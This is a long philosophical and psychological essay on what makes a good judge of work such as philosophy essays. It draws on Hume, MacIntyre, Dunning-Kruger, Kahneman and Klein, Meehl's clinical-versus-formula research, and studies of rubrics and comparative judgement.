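Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, proposed that in some fields people need the same skill to get things right as to recognise when they or anyone else has got them right. Someone who can't write grammatical sentences, for example, won't notice that his sentences are ungrammatical. They tested Cornell students on jokes, logic and grammar. On average, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 62nd.

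These estimates are weak evidence on their own. Suppose every student guesses that he is at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true average is 12.5, will overestimate themselves by 52.5 points, and the top quarter, whose true average is 87.5, will underestimate themselves by 22.5. The result looks much like Kruger and Dunning's, yet no student has less insight than any other. When two measurements are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other, a pattern statisticians call regression to the mean.

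Kruger and Dunning's other findings are harder to explain this way and more relevant to judging results. They invited 17 of the worst performers on the grammar test and 19 of the best to come back and mark five other students' tests. The correlation between the marks a student gave and the true scores averaged 0.66 for the best performers and 0.37 for the worst. After seeing the other tests, the best performers raised their estimates of how they ranked, but the worst performers didn't lower theirs.

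In the last study, 140 students tried ten logic problems. Those in the bottom quarter thought they had solved 5.5 on average, but they had solved 0.3. Kruger and Dunning then gave a randomly chosen half of the students a short lesson in solving such problems, and asked everyone which of their own answers were right. In the bottom quarter, students who had taken the lesson classified 9.3 of their ten answers correctly on average, compared with 3.5 for those who had not. This is good evidence that learning to do something can also teach a person to judge it, at least when a short lesson can cover the whole skill.

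The statistical dispute has continued. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, repeated the grammar and logic studies with about 4,000 people each. They point out that a sensible person will combine how a test went with what she already believed about her ability, and that this alone makes poor performers overestimate themselves and good ones underestimate themselves. But a model in which poor performers are also worse at spotting their own mistakes fitted the data better. Critics writing in The Psychologist reply that it fitted only slightly better, and that the extra assumption explains only a small fraction of the pattern. According to a defence of the original work, also in The Psychologist, researchers can test for insight in other ways that avoid the problem of regression. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020)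 found that people misjudged their own intelligence to the same degree at every level of intelligence, but Hiller (2023) argues that this probably resulted from how the researchers converted people's estimates into IQ scores.

Poor performers probably have somewhat less insight than others, though the difference is much smaller than the original estimates suggest. Kruger and Dunning also limited their claim to fields where doing the work well depends mostly on knowing about it. They give the example of basketball coaches, who may understand the game thoroughly but could never dunk a ball. The Italian experiment suggests that even within basketball, some judgements depend more than others on being able to play, because a coach may understand strategy as well as any player and still miss what a thrower's little finger is doing.

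Philosophy essays seem more like logic problems than free throws. The department therefore has some reason to prefer examiners who can construct a decent argument, but no reason to think its best philosopher is its best examiner.

### Hume's true judges

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), describes a good judge without requiring her to be able to make anything. He observes that people all praise elegance and simplicity in writing and all condemn affectation, but mean quite different things by these words when they discuss particular works. Hume wants a standard that can confirm one person's response to a work and condemn another's, and he looks for it in the responses of people with five characteristics.

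| Characteristic | What Hume says happens without it | An examiner who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Delicacy | The critic notices only the most obvious qualities | Sees that B discusses the word "same" but misses how it answers each party |
| Practice | The verdict is confused and hesitant | Has never marked an essay before |
| Comparison | The critic admires trivial beauties | Has read only weak scripts, and thinks the first tidy one is brilliant |
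| Freedom from prejudice | The critic's natural responses are distorted | Marks down anyone who disagrees with her book |
| Good sense | The critic misses design and reasoning | Enjoys B's sentences but can't follow its argument |

Practice, for Hume, means looking at many works of a kind, and at each more than once, because a first reading involves a "flutter or hurry of thought". He thought florid writing often pleases at first and soon becomes tiresome. An examiner who suspects she was misled by B's cleverness could reread B a week later.

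Hume explains delicacy by retelling a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen gave their opinion of a cask of wine. Both said it was good, but one tasted a little leather in it and the other a little iron. Everybody laughed at them until someone emptied the cask and found an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

Hume compares finding the key to finding a general rule of good writing. The kinsmen's palates would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the cask, but they couldn't have silenced the people who laughed. Likewise, some people would be better critics than others even if nobody had ever stated a rule. A rule helps when a bad critic insists on his own opinion. The better critic can show him the rule, give him examples in which he feels its effect himself, and then prove that it also applies to the work he misjudged.

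Each kinsman missed what the other noticed, so a vintner who acted only on what they agreed on would have learned nothing about the key. Perhaps this is one reason to want several judges. Hume concludes that the joint verdict of critics with all five characteristics "is the true standard of taste and beauty".

### The circle

It is tempting to explain good judges and good work in terms of each other.

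1. Good judges are people who recognise good work.
2. Good work is work that good judges approve.

Either statement may be true, but together they don't identify who is a good judge. Examiners who ranked essays by length could call one another good judges and the longest essays good work, and both statements would fit them.

Kruger and Dunning ran into a mild form of this problem when they tested their students' sense of humour. They needed to know how funny 30 jokes were, so they asked professional comedians to rate them, and eight replied. One comedian's ratings didn't correlate with the others', so they excluded that comedian. This was reasonable, since odd ratings are often careless ones. But it also meant that agreement with other experts helped to decide who counted as an expert, and the excluded comedian may have had the best sense of humour of the eight.

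Jamie Carlin Watson makes the same point about knowledge in The Brains Blog's *Expertise and Cognition*. If experts are the people whom other experts identify, we still have to ask how those others know that they are experts. One alternative is to define experts by how many true beliefs they have, but Watson points out that Copernicus and Newton held many false ones about physics. They may have been better than their contemporaries at telling good explanations from bad ones, which is closer to what an examiner needs.

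Hume saw the difficulty and answered that it is a question of fact whether someone has good sense, delicacy and freedom from prejudice. People can argue about it using evidence, as they do about other facts. This works quite well for some of his characteristics. A department can find out how many essays an examiner has marked, and whether she is a friend of the candidate, without taking a view about B. It works less well for comparison, since a judge needs to have seen excellent works, and somebody has to say which those are. For delicacy, Hume appeals to models that have pleased people in many countries and periods, so he relies on earlier judges to test later ones.

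That is still an improvement on judges who only approve of one another, because people in different centuries are unlikely to share the same friendships and fashions. Hume notes that Homer pleased people in Athens and Rome and still pleased people in Paris and London two thousand years later. But the test is slow, and Hume was too confident about its results. He thought that ranking John Bunyan with Joseph Addison was as absurd as thinking a molehill as high as Tenerife. Many more people now read Bunyan than Addison. Hume had practice, good sense and plenty to compare, so either a judge with these advantages can be badly wrong, or later readers are wrong about Bunyan.

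A further question is whether the judges' approval *makes* a work good. Hume compares beauty with colour. The true colour of a thing is how it looks in daylight to a healthy eye, and a doctor can establish that an eye is healthy without knowing what colour the thing is. If critics' competence could be established independently in a similar way, a work's beauty might consist entirely in their joint verdict. This is more plausible for the taste of wine than for B. If B wrongly claims that two groups of philosophers mean different things by "same", it has a serious fault even if every qualified judge admires it. The joint verdict is therefore better treated as evidence that a philosophy essay is good than as the definition of a good one. Kripke's appeal to the community faces much the same objection.

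### Looking outside the judges

The key in the cask was evidence that didn't come from the kinsmen. Chick sexers had such evidence too, because they could dissect a doubtful bird. An examiner can also find it for a few of her judgements. If she says that B quotes one of its opponents unfairly, her colleague can look up the passage.

But the key confirmed only that the kinsmen had detected iron and leather, not that these made the wine worse. Somebody who liked a hint of leather could have accepted the discovery and praised the wine more highly. Likewise, the examiner and her colleague can both see that B leaves out the usual arguments, but checking the text again won't settle whether this is a fault.

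Some work has effects that people without expertise can see, such as a bridge falling down, a patient recovering or an audience laughing. Because outsiders can see them, these effects can show that a whole profession is mistaken. They are less reliable for judging single cases, since patients sometimes recover despite bad treatment. They may also measure only part of what matters. A bridge can stand for a century and still be ugly and far too expensive, and a comedian can get laughs by insulting someone in the audience.

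It is hard to say what effect a good philosophy essay should have. Perhaps people who read B would stop arguing about the ship, but they might also stop because B confused them or made them feel foolish.

### Goods that belong to a practice

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre describes a practice as a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, through which people achieve goods that they couldn't achieve in other ways. Chess, farming and architecture are practices in his sense, but bricklaying and noughts and crosses are not.

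MacIntyre imagines offering a clever child sweets to play chess, with more sweets for winning. As long as the child wants only the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. But he may come to enjoy the analysis and imagination that chess demands, and then he defeats himself if he cheats. MacIntyre calls sweets, money and fame external goods, because there are always other ways to get them. The goods the child discovers in chess are internal to it. MacIntyre says that people without experience of a practice aren't competent to judge its internal goods.

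Letting only insiders judge makes the account more circular, but MacIntyre's view of history makes it less so. He thinks beginners have to accept the authority of the best standards a practice has reached, but that people can criticise those standards and have often changed them. A tradition in good order is partly an argument about what its goods are. Its judges therefore have to answer to arguments and earlier works, which they cannot alter to suit themselves. The examiners who rank by length have no such constraint. If a new colleague asked why length mattered, they could only say that good judges prefer it.

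A long history of argument isn't enough, however. Astrologers have argued about their methods for roughly two thousand years, and an experienced astrologer can tell a careful horoscope from a careless one. Her verdict on which horoscope better follows the rules of astrology may well be correct. But if a good horoscope is supposed to predict what will happen, the whole tradition is mistaken, and nobody could discover this by asking which horoscopes astrologers admire.

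Chess players can't be mistaken in this way because chess, unlike philosophy, isn't supposed to describe anything outside itself. The examiner and her colleagues can reasonably look to the history of their subject to decide whether an essay should cover both sides, or how much an original idea is worth, but they need more than that history to decide whether B's main claim is true.

### What outsiders miss

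A newcomer could read the whole history of a practice and still be a poor judge. Collins gives one explanation in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), where he distinguishes several reasons why people can't put what they know into words. One is that the limits of human bodies and brains make some knowledge hard to state or use, which he calls somatic tacit knowledge. His main example is balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi could write down the rule for it, but nobody can calculate fast enough to ride by it. Collins suggests that people might be able to balance by following written instructions if bicycles fell over much more slowly.

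Riding through traffic is different because a cyclist has to know when a driver has seen her, how much risk other people will accept and when it would be rude to push in. These things differ between Amsterdam and Beijing, and they change over time. Collins calls this collective tacit knowledge because it belongs to a society. Individuals can get it only by taking part in that society's life, so slowing everything down wouldn't help.

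The basketball players' advantage over the journalists looks somatic, whereas much of an examiner's knowledge of her subject seems to be collective. She knows which arguments every candidate has heard in lectures, which would still surprise a specialist, and which phrases people now use only as padding. If she stopped talking to other philosophers for twenty years, she could still follow an argument, but she might praise an essay for an idea that had since become a cliché.

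This also explains why people can learn so much from conversation. Collins never operated a detector, but he heard which results physicists took seriously and which they joked about. A judge can learn what a group accepts in this way, but the group may still be wrong, as the astrologers are.

### When good judges disagree

Suppose ten experienced examiners compare Essays A and B, and six prefer B. There may still be a standard, because all ten may agree that both essays are far better than Essay C, whose only claim was that it all depends on what you mean by "same". Hume made this point about poets, observing that people who claim all tastes are equal usually have works of similar merit in mind, and forget the principle when someone compares a great poet with a bad one.

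A vote of six to four also doesn't show why the examiners disagree. Some may have read hastily. Others may be marking B as an exam answer, in which case they aren't contradicting those judging it as philosophy. If the examiners exchange reasons and then read both essays again, such disagreements should shrink.

Some disagreement may remain even among competent judges. Hume thought disagreement was blameless when it came from differences of temperament or from the customs of different times and places. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, without having been wrong at any age. One critic is very sensitive to faults, while another "pardons twenty absurdities and defects for one elevated or pathetic stroke". Hume thought no standard could decide between preferences like these, though he thought it an error for a critic to approve of only one kind of writing.

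That could describe the dispute over B. The colleague who prefers A dislikes omissions, while the examiner forgives them for the sake of an insight. If the same four examiners always favour the careful essay and the same six always favour the original one, the two groups probably weigh care and originality differently. Perhaps neither group is wrong, in which case the honest report is that A and B are both good and nothing settles which is better. If the examiners change sides without pattern from one pair of essays to the next, it is more likely that some of them are making mistakes.

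But the examiner thinks B's omission isn't a fault, so she doesn't see herself as forgiving anything. She can't hold this view and also accept that she and her colleague merely differ in temperament. She has to argue that the standard they have been using is wrong.

### Changing the standard

Hume thought that the rules of writing were generalisations about what has pleased people. He believed that the Italian poet Ariosto, whose stories are incoherent and full of interruptions, pleases readers in spite of this, through his other merits. But he allowed that if the supposed faults themselves turned out to please, they couldn't be faults, and critics would have to give up the rule against them.

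A clerk who only applies the department's rubric can't reach this conclusion. He gives B 15 marks and A 16, and he can't tell from the rubric that 15 is too low. The department could add a rule for amending the rubric, such as reviewing any criterion that three examiners object to. The clerk could follow that rule too, but he would need someone else to object.

The examiner may be applying a more general rule, perhaps that a criterion should serve its purpose. If so, she can revise one rule while following another. But she still needs some understanding of what the rubric was for, and she couldn't get that from the rubric.

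Mathematicians have revised their standards in this way, even though they write their rules down more fully than most people. In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof that if infinitely many continuous functions (roughly, functions whose graphs have no jumps) are added up, and the sum settles down to a definite value at every point, then the sum is continuous too. Five years later Niels Henrik Abel pointed to a sum of smooth waves whose graph does jump. In the 1840s other mathematicians found the problem. Such a sum can settle down at every point, but more and more slowly at points closer to the jump. Historians still argue about exactly what Cauchy meant, but mathematicians now distinguish two kinds of convergence and expect a proof to make clear which it uses.

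Abel's example served as the key, since anyone who could follow it could see that something was wrong. It didn't show mathematicians what to require instead. They might have banned infinite sums, but they would have lost many good proofs. The distinction they chose was better because it explained both why Cauchy's argument failed and why similar ones usually worked. MacIntyre suggested a similar test in 1977, writing that a successful scientific theory should make its predecessors newly intelligible.

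The examiner can try to meet the same test. She might say that the department wanted essays to cover both sides because candidates who do so usually understand why the question is hard. B shows that understanding in another way, so the criterion should require the understanding and treat coverage as one sign of it. This explains why the old criterion worked on most scripts but failed on B.

Her colleague may suspect that she has made up a principle to rescue an essay she likes. He can test this by applying the principle to the rest of the pile. It will raise the marks of some essays she found dull and lower the marks of a few that covered both sides without showing an understanding of either. If she accepts those changes too, he should take her proposal seriously.

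## When are experts reliable judges, and when does a formula do better?

Besides testing the examiner's principle on the rest of the pile, her colleague can test whether she marks consistently. If he slips a fresh copy of Essay B into next month's scripts and she gives it 12 marks instead of the 18 she gave it before, he learns that her marking is inconsistent without having to decide how good B is. Psychologists have tested many kinds of expert in roughly this way, and have also compared them with simple formulas. The experts often did worse than their colleagues would have guessed, though their performance depended heavily on what they were judging.

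### Marking the same essay twice

David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure of expertise for fields without an answer key in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They argue that an expert judge has to discriminate, responding differently to different things, and be consistent, responding similarly to similar ones. Neither is enough alone, since an examiner who gives every script the same marks is perfectly consistent, and one who rolls dice would give different scripts different marks.

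Their index divides discrimination by inconsistency. Suppose two examiners each mark three essays out of 10, and mark them again a month later.

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First examiner | 8, 7 | 5, 6 | 2, 2 | 15.5 | 0.33 | 46.5 |
| Second examiner | 6, 4 | 5, 7 | 4, 6 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.33 |

The first examiner's average marks for the three essays are 7.5, 5.5 and 2. The variance of these averages is 7.75, which is doubled because she marked each essay twice, so her discrimination is 15.5. Her inconsistency is the variance between her two marks for the same essay, averaged over the three essays. Those variances are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so their average is 1/3. Dividing discrimination by inconsistency gives an index of 46.5. The second examiner changed every mark by two, and his averages hardly differ from one another,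 so his index is low. Someone who marked a large pile of essays by rolling dice would have an index of about 1.

A low index is a reason to distrust a judge, but a high one shows only that the judge responds steadily to something, not that she judges well. If the colleague who ranks essays by length gave one mark for every 200 words, he would give each essay the same mark both times, so his inconsistency would be zero and his index infinite. The first examiner's index would stay at 46.5 if we subtracted each of her marks from 10, even though her worst essay would then be ranked as her best.

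When people know what they are aiming at, a higher index often goes with greater accuracy. Twelve experienced golfers putted at a cross taped to a mat, and researchers calculated each golfer's index using only how far the balls rolled. Golfers with a higher index tended to putt closer to the cross, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Among 20 students doing hard mental arithmetic, the correlation between index and accuracy was 0.46. But the golfers could all see the cross, whereas the examiner and her colleague disagree about what they should be aiming for.

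The index has also failed to pick out people who ought to be experts. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios. The three groups didn't differ significantly on the index. Without knowing the true risks, nobody could tell whether pilots learn little about judging the weather from flying or learn something that the index doesn't measure.

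An examiner will probably remember an essay as odd as B, which spoils the test, but wine is easier to disguise. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested between 65 and 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four tasted 30 wines, including sets of three glasses poured from the same bottle. About 10 per cent of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10 per cent sometimes scored the same bottle anywhere from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

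*Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* turned this idea into a pass-or-fail test for judges. Few passed, and many of those who failed had worked in the wine industry for years. Gobet distinguishes expertise based on performance from expertise based on reputation, and many wine judges seem to have more of the second kind.

Tasting 30 wines would tire anyone's palate. If several of the wines were about equally good, a small change in a judge's score could also move one of them up or down a medal, though not from bronze to gold. Competitions use panels partly because a single judge's scores vary in this way. Averaging four judges' scores halves the random part of their error if their errors are independent. It does not reduce a bias they share, such as a preference for sweet wine or long essays.

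### Where experience teaches

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that expert intuition fails, while much of Gary Klein's work showed that it succeeds. When they compared their findings over several years, they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) argues that an expert's intuition deserves trust if it meets two conditions.

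1. The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that really do go with what the expert is trying to judge.
2. The expert has had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with rapid and clear feedback.

Klein and Kahneman's early experiences illustrate when expert judgement is reliable and when it is not. Klein studied fire commanders, who had to act before they could compare options. They usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. Fires behave in fairly regular ways, and commanders soon find out whether their decisions worked. Kahneman, as a young man, interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. The training school's statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as confident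 about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

Intensive-care nurses meet both conditions too. Some could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and found a range of cues, some of which had never appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used the cues to train new nurses, much as Biederman and Shiffrar did with novice chicken sexers. Kahneman and Klein say valid cues must be specifiable in principle, even if the expert doesn't know what they are.

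Practice in the wrong environment can make a judge worse. In one story, an early twentieth-century physician had intuitions about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions kept coming true.

Kahneman and Klein also report two lists that Shanteau compiled from studies of experts.

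| Evidence of real expertise | Poor performance despite experience |
|---|---|
| Livestock judges, grain inspectors, soil judges | Personnel selectors, college admissions officers |
| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists |
| Chess masters, test pilots, photo interpreters | Stockbrokers, intelligence analysts |
| Accountants, insurance analysts | Court judges |

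Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argues that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they studied different kinds. Those who studied decisions looked mainly at people like clinical psychologists, who have to judge human behaviour, while those who studied thinking looked at people like physicists, whose problems don't change. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) supports his argument with evidence that weather forecasters predicted temperature and rain very accurately, and that the differences between tasks were much greater than those between forecasters.

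Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were good at some parts of their job and bad at others. Auditors, for example, may do well with unpaid invoices but much less well with signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think most expertise is patchy in this way.

The examiner's expertise is probably uneven too. An essay doesn't change while she judges it, she has read thousands, and colleagues can correct her about a misquotation or a gap in an argument. But they can't tell her for certain whether an essay like B is better than one like A, so her judgement on that question doesn't meet Kahneman and Klein's second condition. The first condition is also hard to check, because she and her colleague disagree about whether covering both sides is a valid cue to quality in this case.

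An examiner may be very confident in a judgement, but Kahneman and Klein say that correct intuitions feel the same as mistaken ones, and that people become confident when their information is consistent, even if they have little of it. So when an examiner flags some pairs of essays as too close to call, her department has to check whether she is wrong more often on those pairs than on the others.

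### The case for formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a short book about two ways of using the same facts about a person. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* explains that in the clinical way, somebody thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion, while in the mechanical way, the facts are put into a formula. Meehl found about 20 studies comparing how well the two predicted outcomes such as how students did at college and whether offenders were caught again. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only some of the information the clinicians had.

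Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of formulas, mostly from psychology and medicine, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). On average the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. They did better in 63 studies, the clinicians in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. It is therefore a slight exaggeration to say that formulas beat experts, since in nearly half the studies an expert would have done as well, though a formula might still have been cheaper.

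Later reviews had similar results. In 2006, researchers who reviewed 67 studies of mental-health predictions put formulas' advantage at 13 per cent in the most rigorous studies. In hiring, predictions of job performance had an average correlation of 0.44 with later performance when a formula combined the information, and 0.28 when people combined it in their heads. Jodi Viljoen and colleagues (2025) found that standard risk-assessment tools predicted reoffending better than professionals' unaided judgement.

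A formula fitted to thousands of past cases has an advantage over a clinician because it uses the outcomes of those cases. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, removed this advantage by building formulas from the clinicians' own judgements. He had 29 clinicians read the results of a personality questionnaire with 11 scales and judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Other people had diagnosed the patients independently. For each clinician, he worked out the weights on the 11 scales that best reproduced that clinician's judgements, then compared the clinician and the model on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

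The gain was small. The clinicians' judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the true diagnoses, and their models' 0.31. A model can do better than the judge it copies because it leaves out her inconsistency. Suppose that a model's verdicts correlate 0.5 with the truth and 0.8 with the judge's verdicts, and that whatever the model fails to copy is just noise. The judge's own correlation with the truth is then 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. If the part left over included some real insight, it would have to correlate at least about 0.17 with the truth for her to match the model. Goldberg's clinicians presumably had insights that his models failed to copy, but apparently these helped their judgements less than the noise hurt them.

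Robyn Dawes went further in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), where he argued that the weights hardly matter. One of his examples was an admissions committee at the University of Oregon, whose ratings of applicants correlated only 0.19 with how the faculty rated the same people as graduate students a few years later. Simply adding up each applicant's college grades, test score and the quality of their college, all put on the same scale and given equal weight, achieved 0.48. (The figures cover only the students who got in, so they may understate what both methods could do with a full set of applicants.)

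A formula that weights all scores equally often works well, even when the ideal weights are different. Suppose the ideal formula counts one score twice as much as another, and the two scores correlate 0.5 with each other. The ideal totals and the equal-weight totals then correlate 0.98, so the two formulas rank people in nearly the same order.

This ought to reassure a department with a rubric. Good argument, understanding and clarity usually go together, so the weight given to each makes little difference across many essays. The weights do matter for B, which does very well on three criteria and very badly on the fourth. The department's equal weights could be almost ideal overall and still put A and B in the wrong order.

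### Exceptions and finished work

Dawes agreed with defenders of expert judgement that somebody had to decide that grades were worth adding up. He thought that experts are good at knowing what to look for and recognising it, but much worse at combining what they find. Hillel Einhorn had found an example in 1972. Pathologists examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored several features of each, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their scores for the features did predict survival.

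If examiners are like those pathologists, the examiner should judge B's argument and its clarity and leave the total to a clerk, which was the purpose of the department's rubric. She might reply that she can't score the two separately and then add them, because whether the omission is a fault depends on what the argument achieves. Einhorn's formula worked because the pathologists could score each feature separately.

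Another reply is that an expert can notice a rare fact that the formula leaves out. Meehl himself gave the standard example, in which a formula correctly predicts that a professor is very likely to go to the cinema on a given evening, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. It would be silly to stick to the formula, and no formula will list everything that might keep him at home.

Experts overrule formulas too often. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that when clinicians could overrule a formula, they reversed more of its correct conclusions than its incorrect ones. Suppose a formula gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and an expert overrules it in 20. If the formula was right in 12 of those 20, the total falls to 76. The expert improves on the formula only if it was wrong in more than half of the cases she overrules, which is hard to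 do when it is wrong in only a fifth of all cases.

A larger set of experiments with newer kinds of formula had similar results. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with an AI system. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when the people alone were better than the system.

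B might be a "broken leg" case, a rare one in which the examiner is right to override the rubric. The department has little to worry about if she makes an exception for one essay in 200 and can explain why, but if she makes one for every fifth essay, it should suspect that she has gone back to marking by impression and only appears to use the rubric.

A more serious reason to doubt that this research applies to examiners is that so much of it is about prediction. Even a perfect judge of an applicant's abilities would often be wrong about how she will turn out, because she may fall ill or fall in love. Essay B, by contrast, is finished, and everything relevant to its quality is on the page. Kahneman and Klein say that formulas most clearly outperform people where cues are weak, because people struggle to detect faint regularities and use them consistently. Formulas also do better where cues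 are almost perfect, because people occasionally stop paying attention. An experienced person can do very well between these extremes. The weather forecasters beat one computer model and did about as well as a regression formula.

The doubt is only partly justified, because some of the studies that Grove and colleagues reviewed were about the present. For instance, formulas did much better than clinicians at telling whether a patient had a throat infection, but somebody could check that diagnosis with a swab. Kahneman and Klein say that building a good formula requires, among other things, a reliable and measurable outcome to fit it to and some assurance that conditions won't change. An essay department has neither, because it could fit a formula only to its examiners' marks, and candidates would write for the formula once they found out what it rewarded.

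So the research doesn't show that a formula would judge B better than the examiner does. But she can't easily dismiss the rubric by saying that her judgement takes more into account, because the clinicians' judgement did too.

### What a model of a judge describes

Goldberg's models are weak evidence that experts add up weighted cues without noticing. Even if a weighted sum can reproduce an expert's verdicts, she may have reached them in another way, because a weighted sum will fit the results of many quite different ways of judging.

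Suppose an examiner scores each essay from 1 to 5 on argument and on clarity, and gives the lower score as her mark. An essay with scores of 5 and 1 gets a mark of 1, and so does an essay with two scores of 1. If all combinations of scores are equally common, the sum of the two scores has a correlation of 0.86 with her marks. A researcher who found this correlation might well conclude, wrongly, that she adds the scores.

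In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman suggested calling models that predict a judge's answers "paramorphic", by analogy with minerals that have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. Such a model may reach the same answers as the judge by a different process. For example, Ellis Page's 1960s program for marking school essays used features such as essay length and the number of commas, and it agreed with a panel of teachers about as well as the teachers agreed with one another. The teachers were presumably not counting commas, but better writers tend to write longer sentences, which tend to have more commas.

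Asking the expert how she judges may not help either. Stichter (2015), in *Philosophical and Psychological Accounts of Expertise and Experts*, reports that experts' explanations often don't match what researchers see them do. Programmers built computer systems from the methods experts described, but the systems often behaved differently from the experts. Stichter also mentions a student of the computer scientist Allen Newell who tried to get a stamp collector to tell him everything relevant he knew. They gave up after about forty hours, with no end in sight.

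So the success of these models doesn't support the view that experts follow rules unconsciously. It doesn't refute that view either, since the examiner who takes the lower mark is following a rule, though not the one in the model. A better test would use essays for which the two rules give different results. If she gives the same overall mark to an essay with marks of 5 and 1 as to one with marks of 1 and 1, she isn't adding the marks.

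The results cause some trouble for the Dreyfus brothers' view that learners must stop relying on rules to get beyond competence. In clinical prediction, people who gave up their rules would usually have done worse. The brothers could reasonably reply that those clinicians weren't experts, because their field never gave them the feedback that makes intuition reliable. But then practitioners can't tell by introspection whether they have reached the last stage, since a clinician and a chess master who have both stopped deliberating may feel equally sure.

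Löwenstein and Sosa are in a better position, because both expected more of a judge than a feeling of fit. If a wine judge gives one glass a bronze and another glass from the same bottle a gold, at least one of those medals isn't a response to how good the wine is. Even if the gold was correct, it would be hard to call it apt, which for Sosa means correct through competence. The judge also hasn't exercised the responsible control that Löwenstein requires, although he hardly had the chance to in a competition with disguised glasses.

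Goldberg's clinicians fit these accounts less easily. Each knew roughly what separates the two kinds of patient but applied that knowledge inconsistently, since a model built from his own verdicts did better than he did. In Ryle's terms, he went wrong in applying criteria, so more criteria wouldn't have helped him, but calculating the answer with a formula would have. Ryle said that technical rules are for the half-trained, yet these were professionals who could have used one every day.

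### Grading essays

Marking is the one job in which people have compared rubrics with unaided judgement of finished work for decades. The Australian education researcher Royce Sadler argued in 2009 that no set of criteria fixed in advance can settle what grade a piece of work deserves. He started from an experience that most people who mark essays have had, of filling in the rubric, looking at the total, and thinking that it can't be right.

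Sadler gave several reasons why this keeps happening. Written work can be judged by dozens of respectable criteria, so any usable rubric leaves some out, and an essay may be remarkable for one of those. The criteria also overlap, so an author may lose marks twice for one fault. For example, an incoherent essay is seldom clear. Finally, a rule for combining the marks that suits most essays will misrepresent some of them. B suffers from the last of these problems and perhaps the first, since the rubric has no line for showing that a question is confused.

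In earlier work, Sadler distinguished manifest criteria, which a judge attends to from the start, from latent ones, which come to mind only when a piece of work makes them relevant. An examiner doesn't normally ask whether an essay is cruel to the people it discusses, but she would mark down one that was. Trying to list every latent criterion would make the rubric unusable, and she would still need to recognise any that were left out.

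Sadler concluded that examiners should judge the work as a whole and then use criteria to explain the grade. His argument for judging the whole first is incomplete. He showed that a rubric's total can be wrong when an examiner's overall impression is right, but the wine judges and the clinicians also formed overall impressions. If an examiner's impression of the same essay changes by three marks from one week to the next, a rubric that is slightly unfair to B may be fairer to everybody else.

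Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics in 2007. They found that rubrics can make marking more reliable, especially if they are written for the particular task and come with sample scripts and training for the markers. They also found that using a rubric doesn't by itself make the marks valid. Examiners may agree more closely about something other than quality, as they would if they all applied the clerk's rule about 300 words.

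Comparative judgement is meant to use an examiner's overall impression without asking her for a mark. She reads two essays and says which is better. She and other judges repeat this with different pairs, and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale. The usual model assumes that the chance of a judge preferring one essay to another depends only on how far apart the two are on that scale. If they are level, the chance is 50 per cent. If one is ahead by one unit, judges choose it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it is ahead by two, about 88 per cent. The psychologist Louis Thurstone developed the idea behind this in the 1920s, and schools and exam boards began to try it on written work much later.

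The method has no weights or preset criteria, so most of Sadler's complaints don't apply to it. It also doesn't matter whether a judge is generous or harsh, because judges only choose between two essays. In 2019, San Verhavert and colleagues pooled 49 assessments of this kind. They found that each piece of work needed 10 to 14 comparisons for the scale to reach a reliability of 0.7, where 1 is perfect, and 26 to 37 for it to reach 0.9.

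Those are good figures, but the method takes a lot of reading. With 100 essays and 14 comparisons for each, the judges make 700 comparisons, or 1,400 readings, although rereading an essay may be quick. Marking every essay twice with a rubric takes 200 readings. Rubric marks would also be more reliable if departments paid for as many readers. If one examiner's marks have a reliability of 0.5, the average of two independent examiners has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of 14 has 0.93. So part of the advantage people attribute to comparing essays may come from having more judges.

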